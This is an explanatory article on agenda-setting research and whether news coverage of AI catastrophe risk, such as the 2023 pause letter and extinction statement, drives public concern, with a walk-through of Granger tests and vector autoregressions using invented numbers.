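# Does news coverage of AI risk drive public concern? Agenda-setting tests and their evidence

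## What would it mean for news coverage of AI risk to drive public concern?

Agenda-setting is the claim that the amount of news coverage an issue gets affects how important the public thinks it is. The political scientist Bernard Cohen gave the idea its best-known wording in a 1963 book on the press and foreign policy. He wrote that the press may often fail to tell people what to think, but it is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what ..." (quoted in *Agenda Setting Theory*, an online course text). Communication researchers have tested the claim since Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw compared voters' priorities with the news in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential election.

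People now make the same claim about AI. Since 2023, newspapers and broadcasters have carried warnings from researchers and company heads that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or escape human control. Over the same period, many people have told pollsters that AI worries them. Catastrophe coverage is news about AI causing human extinction, loss of human control or a comparable disaster. It is only one part of AI news, which also includes product launches, share prices, deepfakes and jobs.

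If news coverage drives public concern about AI risk, then fewer people would have worried had newspapers run half as many stories about it while AI companies released the same products. It isn't enough that coverage and concern rose in the same months.

There is reason to expect news coverage of AI risk to affect public concern. McCombs argues in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* that people adopt the news media's priorities most readily when a subject seems relevant to them and they feel unsure about it. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of which AI harms the news media emphasise, adds that coverage matters especially for new technologies, because ordinary citizens have little direct experience of them. This second argument applies better to AI catastrophe than to chatbots, which anyone can try. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people's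 beliefs about one came from the news, films or somebody they know.

### What "concern" can mean

Research on public concern about AI covers at least five different outcomes, and a result about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

- Awareness: whether a person has heard the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone can know the argument well and think it nonsense.
- Search interest: the relative frequency of web searches for a term. A search can come from fear, but also from curiosity or homework.
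- Polled worry: the share of survey respondents who say they are concerned about a stated AI risk. The pollster brings the subject up, so a person who hasn't thought about it for months can still count as worried.
- Belief in the probability of catastrophe: the chance a person gives it. Someone who puts it at 2% may lose more sleep than someone who puts it at 20%.
- Issue importance: the share of people who name an issue among the most important when they have to choose between issues.

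Cohen's sentence bears most directly on issue importance. Agenda-setting concerns salience, which is how prominent an issue is in people's minds, as distinct from what they believe about it. How likely people think a catastrophe is falls under what Cohen called "what to think." If articles about extinction raise readers' estimates of the risk, that is persuasion, and it could happen without AI rising in anyone's list of national problems. Months of coverage might also put AI on everybody's mind without changing their estimates.

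Besides the agenda of issues, McCombs describes an agenda of attributes, meaning the aspects of an issue that the news dwells on. AI is the issue here, and catastrophe is one of its attributes. Catastrophe coverage might therefore lead people to picture AI as a threat rather than a homework helper, even if it didn't make them think of AI more often. Researchers can't detect that change by counting all AI news together.

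Survey wording can also make it unclear which outcome is being measured. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their agreement may not reflect issue importance, because they didn't have to give up any other priority, and they might never have mentioned AI if the pollster had asked an open question about the country's problems.

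### How researchers measure coverage and concern

Coverage volume is the number or share of news items on a subject in a given period. Researchers usually measure it by searching an archive for keywords and counting the hits, but the count can be very misleading. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched a Swedish news archive for opinion pieces containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" between 2000 and October 2023. They found 318 but kept only 74 after reading them all, because the rest mentioned AI only in passing. Three coders then sorted the 74 by whether the main argument was about a short-term risk, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk at all. Only the long-term group comes close to catastrophe coverage, and even that includes hypothetical scenarios short of extinction.

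Automated methods handle far more text but identify its subject less precisely. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used FrameNet, a catalogue of typical situations and the words that evoke them, to compare AI news before and after ChatGPT. Warning language made up a much larger share afterwards. Language describing a risky situation also grew, though only about 48% of those passages named AI as part of the situation. The paper also noted more references to "AI risks" that left the risk unspecified, so a reader may think of extinction or of a forged photograph. These findings describe the tone of AI news in general.

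Most researchers measure search interest with Google Trends. Google divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, then scales the result from 0 to 100. A score of 50 means the term had half the share of searches it had at its peak, but does not show how many people searched for it. Google warns in its tips for using the service that Trends data are not polls.

Pollsters measure worry by asking a sample of people a fixed question and counting the answers. They find the trend by asking the same question again some months later.

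Issue importance is harder to measure. The traditional measure is Gallup's question, "What is the most important problem facing this country today?" Some pollsters ask about the most important "issue" instead, but Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that the two versions get strikingly similar answers. Both mostly track how badly people think things are going in an area. That probably makes people less likely to name AI catastrophe, which has not happened and so is not a current problem in the way that inflation can be. Importance is also relative, as Good Authority's *What is issue importance* points out, because people have limited time and attention. A banking crisis could push AI down the list even while worry about AI was growing.

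Some researchers have respondents rate each problem separately instead of choosing among them, so the scores for all problems can rise at once. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) asked how important each problem was, whether the government should do more about it, how much the respondent cared about it, and how often the respondent talked about it. They added the answers into a score from 4 to 20 for each problem.

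### Four explanations for the same rise

If news coverage of AI risk and public concern both rise over a few months, at least four explanations could account for it, and they differ on what should have changed first.

If news coverage drives public concern, coverage should rise first and concern should follow, most of all among the people who saw the most coverage. How long this takes is much less clear. *Explicating the Time Factor in Media Agenda-Setting Research* (2026) reports that many studies still take their time lags from decade-old guidelines without testing them. A researcher who can choose a lag of one, four or twelve weeks has several chances to find a match between coverage and concern.

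In reverse agenda-setting, public interest or worry rises first and news coverage follows. Searches, social media discussion or worry in polls increase, and editors, who can see what their readers look up, commission more stories. Bruinsma and colleagues describe a study of South Korean presidential elections in which influence over the agenda shifted partly from the news media to the public and automated accounts.

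Coverage and concern may also rise together because of a common cause, such as a product launch, even if neither affects the other. They may respond to it at different speeds. Suppose a company releases a chatbot on a Monday, and newspaper stories about it peak on Wednesday, two days later. People try the chatbot over the next three weeks, many find it unnerving, and worry peaks on day 21. Coverage peaked 19 days before worry but caused none of it. Anyone who had only the data on coverage and worry, and no record of the launch, would see the order that agenda-setting implies.

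Finally, coverage and concern may increase each other. More coverage this week would bring more concern next week, which would bring more coverage the week after. Neither would consistently come first, but past levels of each should help predict the other. Something would still have to start the loop, such as an AI product launch.

These explanations can all be partly true. A launch might cause most of a rise in worry and coverage of the launch might add a few points, in which case the useful question is how many points the coverage added.

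### Spring 2023

In the spring of 2023 one major launch and four prominent warnings fell within eleven weeks.

- 14 March: OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model for paying users of ChatGPT. ChatGPT had gone viral late in 2022, and Google and the Chinese company Baidu had already announced chatbots of their own, as Capelouto (2023), in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*, reported.
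- 22 March: this is the date on the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- 29 March: Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about advanced AI, argued in TIME that the likeliest result of building superhuman AI under present conditions was the death of everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs.
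- 1 May: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, confirmed having left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) covered the departure the next day.
- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories.

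DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023) reported that the pause letter came out on Wednesday 29 March, a week after its printed date, and Yudkowsky's article of the 29th also describes it as published that day. If searches about AI danger had risen on 25 March, a researcher who trusted the printed date would conclude that the letter had caused the rise, but the later date would put the rise before the letter.

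The warnings also differed in content. Yudkowsky's article and the May statement were about extinction. The pause letter warned of loss of control, but also of propaganda and job automation, and Hinton spoke at length about convincing fakes. A newspaper could cover the letter or Hinton's remarks in detail and print very little about catastrophe.

Suppose a pollster asked people in February and again in June whether AI worried them, and the worried share rose by ten points. A believer in agenda-setting would attribute the rise to news coverage between the two polls. Within days of the pause letter, Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, listed the *Financial Times*, *Wired*, *The New York Times* and a dozen other outlets that had reported on it. Far more people presumably read those reports than read the letter.

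But some of the worry came before the latest wave of news. The Center for AI Safety told journalists on 30 May that its statement affirmed "growing public sentiment", and cited a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity's future. The Center was using public concern to seek coverage, which is how reverse agenda-setting would work. However, the poll followed months of AI news, which may have influenced its result.

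The launch of GPT-4 could be a common cause of news coverage and public concern. It helped bring about the warnings, since the signatories of the pause letter asked labs to stop building systems more powerful than GPT-4, and it also gave users their own reason to feel uneasy. O'Brien, who covered the May statement for the Associated Press, wrote that worries about AI outsmarting humans had intensified with the new generation of chatbots. The same eleven weeks could also fit a feedback loop: the launch unsettles people, some of them sign a letter, newspapers report it, a poll finds more worry, and campaigners cite the poll in their next press release.

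Two polls are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Weekly polls would help separate the effect of GPT-4's release from that of the letter, published fifteen days later, but even more frequent polling could not separate the letter's effect from that of an article that appeared the same day.

The launch and the warnings also differ in how they could reach people. Someone could use GPT-4 and draw conclusions without reading the news, but hardly anyone outside the field could have come across the pause letter except through the news or social media. For a launch, it makes sense to ask whether the event or its coverage raised public concern. A warning has almost no effect on the public until somebody passes it on, so the question is whether heavy coverage raises concern more than light coverage.

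### Why campaigners and critics need the answer

Campaigners for limits on AI development seek coverage because they think governments will not act on a danger that few voters have heard of. This reasoning is sensible if news coverage drives public concern. If AI launches cause most of the concern, a press campaign between launches will achieve little, and campaigners might accomplish more by talking to legislators or preparing for the next release. The value of coverage also depends on which of the five outcomes a campaign needs. Awareness is easy to raise, but a legislator weighing a difficult vote will care more about issue importance. Some people who share the campaigners' fears doubt that publicity helps, since news that AI is powerful may attract people who want to build it.

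Critics begin with the harm that coverage might do. Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University, told DW that statements like the pause letter were "meant to get people worried". Others objected to which risks the letter emphasized. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, a former head of ethical AI research at Google, accused the letter's backers of ignoring harms already happening. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut complained that lesser risks never get "Hollywood-level attention". Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, replied that people should take both kinds of risk seriously.

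Fabrizio Gilardi, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and three co-authors generalized the critics' concern in 2024. The Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary of their article, lists four competing narratives about generative AI: that it threatens human existence, that its benefits justify moving fast, that the immediate harms deserve priority, and that governments should deal with both immediate and existential risks. Gilardi and colleagues warn that whichever narrative dominates can skew policy and research, and they call for independent study of the interests behind each. They also found that 46% of newspaper articles on generative AI were negative. That figure covers generative AI in general rather than its risks specifically, and it doesn't measure how readers responded.

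Campaigners and the critics who blame the press for panic disagree about whether public worry is good, but both tend to assume that coverage causes it. If people came to worry mainly by using chatbots, the campaigners' press work has achieved less than they believe, and newspapers deserve less of the blame. If coverage does raise worry, the critics still have to show that the worry is excessive, because people also learn about real dangers from the news.

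## How good is the evidence that news coverage sets public priorities on other issues?

Researchers have tested agenda-setting on wars, crime, inflation and pollution for more than fifty years, so they know far more about how it works for those issues than for AI. Early studies found strong correlations between news coverage and public priorities, but these were weak evidence that coverage caused the priorities.

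### Chapel Hill and the 1960s

In September and October 1968, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, because they expected these voters to be the most open to campaign news. They asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying, and grouped the answers under five issues: foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded the political news in nine outlets that reached the town (five newspapers, two newsmagazines and two television networks). The amount of major coverage an issue received correlated with the voters' emphasis on it at +.97, where +1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

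The match is unlikely to be luck. There are 120 ways to rank five issues, so two unrelated rankings would agree completely less than 1% of the time. But several things other than agenda-setting would produce a match. In 1968 American soldiers were dying in Vietnam and riots had broken out in dozens of cities. Editors would have covered both and voters would have worried about both, even if nobody had taken their priorities from a newspaper. Editors who knew that their readers feared crime might also have printed more about crime. Interviewing 10,000 voters would not have helped, because the correlation would still rest on five issues at one moment.

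Other researchers repeated the design in many places. According to McCombs, most of the correlations are +.50 or better, but they vary a lot. The correlation between the concerns of residents of Pamplona, Spain, and those of their main local newspaper was +.90 in 1995, while a 1986 mayoral election in Japan produced +.39. In Buenos Aires in 1997, the correlation rose from +.43 in September to +.80 in October, just before legislative elections, which McCombs takes as a sign that voters were learning from the news. But candidates also campaign hardest in the last weeks, and both reporters and voters listen to them, so campaigning could also explain the rise.

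G. Ray Funkhouser's *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973) covered a whole decade and compared news coverage with official statistics, neither of which the Chapel Hill study did. Funkhouser ranked 14 issues by the number of newsmagazine articles about them and by the answers to Gallup's most-important-problem question. The two rankings correlated at +.78. But the coverage often did not match the official statistics. Coverage of the Vietnam War, for instance, peaked well before the number of American troops there did. Funkhouser's companion article, *Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s* (1973), concluded that prominent issues did not necessarily deserve the attention at the time they got it.

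If coverage had simply mirrored events, we couldn't tell which of the two the public was following. Funkhouser's figures suggest that people followed the coverage. But troop numbers are a crude measure of a war. The first large deployments were bigger news than the later ones, and they may also have alarmed more families directly.

### Experiments with altered newscasts

Iyengar and colleagues avoided the problem of common causes by controlling what people saw. In November 1980 they paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to watch recordings of the previous evening's network news on four consecutive days. They said they were studying how the public evaluates news programs, but they had edited the tapes so that one group of 13 people saw a total of eighteen minutes about weaknesses in American defense and a control group of 15 saw no defense stories.

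A day after the last broadcast, people in the first group rated defense as more important than their answers from before the broadcasts predicted, and the control group rated it as less important. The gap was 1.69 points on the 4-to-20 importance scale. Defense rose from sixth to second among the eight problems in the first group and stayed at about the same rank in the control group. None of the other seven problems showed a significant effect.

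In a second experiment, in February 1981, three groups of 14 or 15 people each saw extra stories about one issue, either defense, pollution or inflation. Defense rose from sixth to fourth in its group's ranking, and pollution rose from fifth to second. Eight stories about inflation had no detectable effect, but inflation's average score had started at 18.5 out of 20, so it had little room to rise.

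Because the researchers chose who saw which stories, neither events nor the viewers' existing interests can easily explain the difference. But the groups were tiny, and the researchers randomized whole viewing sessions of five to ten people who could chat, so the 28 people in the first experiment provide fewer than 28 independent observations. The researchers took their final measurement only 24 hours after the last broadcast. Larry Bartels, in *Messages received*, called laboratory studies like these the most convincing demonstrations of media effects so far, but doubted how well they apply outside the laboratory.

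The experiments also leave a gap between what news can do and what it does in practice. *Iyengar and Kinder*, a set of notes on adambrown.info about the book that followed these experiments, points out that the media try to select stories that will interest the public. An experimenter can insert a pollution story at random, but an editor usually has a reason for running one. According to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2017), a few outlets have since agreed to randomize when they published real stories, and publication raised social media discussion of the subject by 19.4% on the first day.

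### Allowing for real conditions

Roy Behr and Shanto Iyengar returned to ordinary news in *Television News, Real-World Cues, and Changes in the Public Agenda* (1985). They studied energy, inflation and unemployment in the United States from 1974 to 1980, comparing CBS's evening news with national polls. These issues suited them because the government publishes figures on how bad each problem is. In simplified form, the relationship to estimate is:

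*concern now = a + b × earlier concern + c × coverage + d × real conditions*

If c stays above zero, coverage predicts concern beyond what real conditions explain. Suppose fuel prices jump, coverage of energy doubles, and the share of people naming energy as the top problem rises from 12% to 20%. If similar price jumps without extra coverage raised concern by five points in the past, coverage could explain about three of the eight points.

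Behr and Iyengar found that coverage added to public concern, especially when a story led the broadcast, though the effect differed from issue to issue. They also tested for reverse agenda-setting, in which public concern affects coverage, and found that it mostly did not occur. That result comes from a time when a few networks dominated the news and editors had no live count of what people were reading. In a dissertation on the 2020 US election, Zhang (2021) found influence in both directions, though the news affected the public more than the reverse.

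This method's weak point is its measure of real conditions. Drivers in the 1970s queued for hours at gas stations, which a price index does not measure. Anything people noticed that was not in the index could be counted in c as an effect of the news. The problem is worse for AI catastrophe, because there is no monthly measure of how close we are to one.

### The average effect, and why studies disagree

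In *A Meta-Analysis of News Media's Public Agenda-Setting Effects, 1972–2015*, Luo, Burley and colleagues (2019) combined 67 studies and found an average correlation of +.49 between news coverage and public priorities. This means the two share about a quarter of their variation (.49² = .24). Most of the studies were not experiments, so the correlation measures how closely coverage and priorities agree, and the news may cause only part of that agreement.

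Much of the variation in findings comes from differences in study design. In *A Matter of Perspective*, Geiß (2022) reviewed the literature, including the meta-analysis, and found that studies comparing a whole ranking of issues, as McCombs and Shaw did, consistently support agenda-setting. Studies of one issue over time, or of individual people, often find weaker effects or effects that appear only under certain conditions.

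News coverage can match the priorities of a group much more closely than those of individuals. *Who Is Affecting Who*, a study of 72,344 Twitter users, compared the issues each person posted about with those that news organizations emphasized. The average correlation was only +.20, and it was negative for 18.3% of users. Posting about an issue isn't the same as thinking it important, but the result seems hard to reconcile with the +.97 correlation from Chapel Hill.

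A correlation of .20 for individuals and one of .90 for a group can both be right. A correlation of .20 means that coverage accounts for 4% of the variation in one person's priorities, while the other 96% comes from influences such as job, family and politics. If those influences differ at random between people, they mostly cancel out in an average. Averaging across 100 people shrinks the remaining variation from .96 to .0096, and the correlation between coverage and the group's average priorities becomes the square root of .04 / (.04 + .0096), or about .90. A weak tendency in individuals can therefore produce a close match between coverage and the group's priorities. Politicians see the group's priorities, so the tendency could still matter to them. But a correlation of .90 does not mean that the typical reader adopts the newspaper's priorities.

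Geiß also analyzed surveys from the German elections of 2009, 2013 and 2017 in 20 ways, covering 23 issues, and every analysis supported agenda-setting. Because all 20 analyses used the same data, they show that the result holds across methods, but they are not 20 independent confirmations. The size of the effect depended heavily on the method, and the individual-level analyses found a weaker effect at the later elections. *What influences media effects on public perception* (Vu, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) compared 16 countries and found that the strength of the effect varied with economic development and media freedom, as well as with people's age and education.

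### Issues that people know only from the news

Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the issues studied. Zucker (1978), in *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence*, argued that the news has more influence when an issue is less "obtrusive", meaning that people are less likely to experience it directly. Most people notice inflation when they buy groceries, for example, but few can check the state of a distant river. Zucker compared television coverage with national polls and found, as expected, that coverage appeared to lead concern about pollution, drug abuse and energy, but not about the cost of living, unemployment or crime. The inflation result in the New Haven experiments also fits this pattern. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe the evidence for agenda-setting as mixed but positive overall, and strongest for unobtrusive issues.

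People have no direct experience of AI catastrophe, so Zucker's argument predicts that news coverage of it will have a large effect on how important people consider it. The effect should be smaller for AI in general, which many people use at work. A study that measured all AI news together might find a weak effect and miss a stronger one for catastrophe.

Zucker added a second condition, that the news has more influence the less time an issue has been prominent. By that reasoning, an extinction warning in the spring of 2023 should have influenced the public more than a similar warning does after three years of such warnings.

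One reason to doubt that the effect would be so large is that people may draw their own conclusions about catastrophe from the AI they use, as some may have done with GPT-4.

News coverage can also fail to raise concern about an issue because the issue is too abstract. *The Media Agenda-Setting Effect of Concrete versus Abstract Issues* (Yagade and Dozier, 1990) found that coverage affected public concern about drug abuse and energy, which people can picture easily, but not about the nuclear arms race or the federal budget deficit. All four are fairly remote from most people's lives, so Zucker's distinction does not explain the difference. AI catastrophe seems more like the arms race than drug abuse, although stories about a specific machine doing a specific thing might make it easier to picture.

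People also differ in what McCombs calls "need for orientation", the mix of relevance and uncertainty that makes them receptive to the news. In a study of voters that McCombs cites, the correlation between newspapers' priorities and voters' own was +.29 among those with a low need, +.59 in the middle group and +.68 among those with a high need. For television the figures were +.05, +.41 and +.55. Someone who regards extinction by AI as science fiction belongs in the low group, and even heavy coverage would probably have little effect on them. McCombs argues that saturation coverage of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky failed to set the public's agenda because Americans did not consider the affair relevant to how well Clinton governed.

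Finally, catastrophe coverage may be too scarce to affect public priorities. Bruinsma and colleagues describe research in Sweden by Shehata and Strömbäck, who found that heavily covered issues came to seem more important to the public over time, while issues low on the media's agenda did not. If coverage has to reach some threshold to have this effect, a few hundred stories about extinction over a year might fall below it.

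### Disputed technologies

In *Media Coverage and Public Opinion on Scientific Controversies* (1981), the sociologist Allan Mazur proposed a more specific hypothesis: public opposition to a disputed technology rises and falls with the amount of news coverage, even if the stories are balanced. A reader who sees one expert call a technology dangerous and another call it safe learns that experts disagree, and may decide that caution is sensible. Mazur's main cases were nuclear power and the fluoridation of drinking water. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, opposition to nuclear power jumped, then partly subsided as coverage declined.

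If Mazur's hypothesis holds for AI, an article quoting one researcher who fears extinction and another who calls the idea nonsense would still make readers more hostile to AI. The balance that critics of alarming coverage often ask for would therefore do little to calm readers.

In the Three Mile Island case, the accident itself may have changed public opinion, since it gave reporters something to write about and also gave the public evidence that reactors can fail. Opposition might have risen just as much with half the coverage, and faded as people saw that no disaster had followed. Stories about an accident are also seldom neutral, so it is hard to know whether their number or their content changed people's minds. To isolate the effect of the amount of coverage, a researcher needs periods in which coverage grows without an accident and without turning more negative.

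Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002) came closer to such a case with genetically modified food in Britain, where coverage surged in 1999 without anything like a reactor accident. In *The Media and Genetically Modified Foods*, they reported that people saw more risk when coverage peaked and less once it declined, as Mazur would expect. But people also came to see less benefit, and this did not recover. That suggests that the content of the stories had some effect of its own, and that some of the effect lasts after coverage declines.

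Opposition is also an opinion rather than a priority, so evidence for Mazur's hypothesis would be evidence of persuasion, not of agenda-setting.

### Nuclear war and climate change

Full-scale nuclear war is the closest precedent for AI catastrophe, since both could kill most people and nobody has lived through either. In *The Perceived Threat of Nuclear War, Salience, and Open Questions*, Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986) examined why few Americans named nuclear war when pollsters asked an open question about the most important problem, although many said they feared it when asked directly. They found that the share who named it rose and fell with news coverage. Heavy coverage apparently brought to mind a fear people already had. Agenda-setting predicts this pattern, but arms talks and missile deployments could have changed both coverage and concern.

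Making people think of nuclear war did not necessarily make them think it was more likely. In late 1983 scientists announced that a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter", and about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. In a master's thesis on the two campaigns, Powell writes that despite the enormous attention, nuclear war appears to have seemed no more imminent to the public than before, and suggests that people may have reached a saturation point. This doesn't contradict Schuman and colleagues, because they studied salience, while Powell describes how imminent people thought nuclear war was. But the 1983 case gives campaigners little reason to hope that coverage of AI catastrophe will raise the public's estimate of the risk.

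The longer history of nuclear weapons shows that a danger can grow while the public loses interest. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes cycles of activism and passivity, with a long passive stretch from 1963 to the late 1970s, while the superpowers kept adding to their arsenals. The FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016), written to help advocates of disarmament, called the nuclear threat significant and growing but found that it ranked exceptionally low among Americans' concerns. Evidently the size of a threat does not keep people worried unless something reminds them of it, which could be the news, a protest movement or a president's speech.

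Research on climate change has gone further in separating these influences. In *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of how threatening Americans found climate change between 2002 and 2010. They then tested whether the index followed extreme weather, new scientific information, media coverage, the positions of political leaders, or the efforts of advocacy groups. Extreme weather had no detectable effect on overall concern, and scientific information had only a small one. Media coverage, political leaders and advocacy groups all had important effects.

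However, Brulle and colleagues also found that media coverage depended largely on political leaders' actions and the state of the economy. If a senator's speech leads to fifty articles that worry readers, the coverage caused the worry, but an advocate who wants more worry might do better to persuade senators than to pitch stories to editors. The warnings from AI company heads in 2023 could have worked the same way, with newspapers passing on a concern that began with prominent people.

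The climate index measures how worried poll respondents are about a stated threat rather than how important they consider the issue. Nine years of quarterly data also provide only 36 observations, which is few for so many possible causes. Nor can quarterly data show the order of events within a quarter. If a burst of stories in January preceded a rise in concern in March, the data would look the same as if the rise had come first.

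## How does a Granger test work, and what can it show about coverage and concern?

Researchers with weekly or daily figures, rather than quarterly ones, can check whether coverage or concern rose first, usually with a Granger test. The economist Clive Granger proposed the test in 1969 to check whether past values of one series help predict another series better than that other series' own past values do alone. Coverage "Granger-causes" searches if last week's news coverage of AI and last week's searches about AI together predict this week's searches better than last week's searches alone.

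The term "Granger causality" is misleading. According to Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger*, Granger wrote simply of "causality", and people now always add his name to distinguish the idea from causality based on control. Control here would mean changing the coverage and seeing whether searches changed. Mises Wire's *Depends on what the word “cause” means*, an article hostile to the method, quotes Granger and Paul Newbold as writing that "a better term might be temporally related".

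### Predicting searches with and without coverage

Search interest suits the test because Google Trends can supply a figure for every week. The first step is to predict each week's searches from the previous week's alone:

*searches this week = a + b × searches last week + error*

The *b* term is there because weeks with many searches tend to follow one another. News coverage persists in the same way. Wells, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Temporal Turn in Communication Research*, give the example of a politician's gaffe, which brings heavy coverage one day, follow-up stories the next and some analysis later in the week. Without the *b* term, any series that happened to be high during a month with many searches would seem to predict searches.

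The second step is to add last week's coverage:

*searches this week = a + b × searches last week + c × coverage last week + error*

For each equation, a computer finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make the errors as small as possible. Squaring the weekly errors and adding them up gives the residual sum of squares, or RSS. The larger model always fits at least as well as the smaller one, since it could set *c* to zero. Even a column of lottery numbers would reduce the RSS slightly. The F-test shows whether the reduction is bigger than a useless series would usually produce:

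*F = [(RSS of smaller model − RSS of larger model) / q] ÷ [RSS of larger model / (n − k)]*

Here *q* is the number of coverage terms added, *n* is the number of weeks predicted, and *k* is the number of parameters in the larger model. *Autoregressive approaches to import-export time series I* (2015) gives the same formula for trade data.

In an invented example, a researcher predicts searches about AI in 100 weeks, using one lag (the previous week). Adding coverage reduces the RSS from 400 to 360. The larger model has three parameters (*a*, *b* and *c*), so F = 40 / (360 / (100 − 3)), or about 10.8. If past coverage did not help to predict searches, F would exceed 3.9 only one time in 20, and would reach 10.8 about once in 700 tries. The researcher can be fairly confident that it does help.

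But adding coverage reduces the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) only from 2.0 points to 1.9, on a scale of 0 to 100. F is large mainly because there are so many weeks. With 30 weeks and the same 10% reduction in the RSS, F would be only 3.0, below the cutoff of 4.2 for a series that short. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) therefore treats a positive Granger test as evidence that an effect isn't zero, not as a measure of its size. The size depends on *c*. If *c* were 0.05, a week with 100 extra stories would typically be followed by a week with five extra points of search interest.

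And if the coverage series includes every story that mentions AI, a positive test says nothing specific about catastrophe coverage.

### Running the test in the other direction

To test for reverse agenda-setting, the researcher swaps the two series:

*coverage this week = d + e × coverage last week + f × searches last week + error*

and compares this with a model that leaves out searches. It is important to run both tests, because a positive result for coverage does not rule out a positive result for searches. If only the first test is positive, the order fits agenda-setting. If only the second is positive, it fits reverse agenda-setting. Two positive results could come from a feedback loop or from events that affect both.

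Kwak, An and colleagues (2018), in *What We Read, What We Search*, ran both tests on 37,056 pairs of countries. For each pair, they compared how often one country's news media mentioned the other country with how often people in the first country searched for it, over 404 days in 2016 and 2017. Only the news-first test was positive for 2,594 pairs, only the search-first test for 5,817, and both for 6,698. Neither test was positive for the other 21,947. Where only one test was positive, searches came first more than twice as often as news.

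People have many reasons to search for a foreign country that have nothing to do with the news, such as a holiday or a football match, so this result may be weaker evidence against agenda-setting than it seems. Kwak and colleagues also describe a study by Towers and co-authors of Ebola in the United States, which used a Granger test and found that news coverage was a significant driver of web searches. Hardly any Americans had direct experience of Ebola, so we would expect that result from Zucker's argument about unobtrusive issues. AI catastrophe seems more like Ebola than like a foreign country, because people have no direct experience of it either.

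### Vector autoregression and impulse responses

A vector autoregression (VAR) is a set of equations that predict each series from the past values of every series. With two series, it consists of the two larger models above, estimated together. The Granger tests then check whether the coefficients linking one series to past values of the other are zero.

The main advantage of a VAR is that it can trace what happens after a surprise. Suppose a researcher estimates these equations, again with invented numbers, where both series are measured as differences from their usual levels:

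*coverage this week = 0.5 × coverage last week + 0.2 × searches last week*

*searches this week = 0.3 × coverage last week + 0.4 × searches last week*

If newspapers print ten more stories than expected in week 0 while searches stay at their usual level, coverage in week 1 is still 5 stories above normal (0.5 × 10) and searches are 3 points above normal (0.3 × 10). In week 2, coverage is 3.1 stories above normal (0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 3) and searches are 2.7 points above normal (0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 3). The path each series follows after the surprise is its impulse response.

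| Week | Extra stories | Extra search interest (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The ten stories are associated with a total of 12.5 extra points of search interest once we include all the later weeks. If we set the 0.2 to zero, so that searches no longer lead to more coverage, the total falls to 10. The feedback loop therefore accounts for a fifth of the response. A Granger test alone would have shown only that both links exist.

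However, an impulse response depends on an assumption about what happens within a single week. Suppose that in weeks when coverage is ten stories higher than expected, searches are usually four points higher than expected. The equations can't show which caused which, because they contain only past values. The four points count as an effect of coverage if the researcher assumes that coverage moves first, but none of them do if the researcher assumes that searches move first. A careful researcher reports the results under both assumptions.

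A VAR can also include a third series. *Who leads who follows*, a study of Twitter messages during the 113th US Congress, used VARs to compare the topics that legislators and citizens discussed. Legislators were more likely to follow public discussion than to lead it, even after the researchers controlled for media influence. But each added series adds parameters to every equation. With three series and four lags, each equation has 13, which is a lot to estimate from 100 weeks of data.

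### Checks before trusting the result

The F-test assumes that the series are stationary, which roughly means that they return to a stable level after a disturbance. If *b* is 0.5, a jump of 16 points shrinks to 8, then 4, then 2. If *b* is 1, the jump never fades and the series wanders. When two series both wander, the usual cutoff for F is unreliable, and unrelated series can pass the test far too often. Granger shared the 2003 Nobel prize in economics partly for work on this problem. The Nobel Prize website's page *Clive W.J. Granger* credits him with showing that methods for stationary data could give "wholly misleading results" on nonstationary data.

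The standard remedy is differencing, which replaces each week's level with the change since the week before. Weekly search figures of 40, 46 and 45 become changes of +6 and −1. *Triggered* (de Kock and Hovy, 2026) used differencing to study how extremist forums respond to the news, and then kept a series only if two separate tests both indicated that it was stationary.

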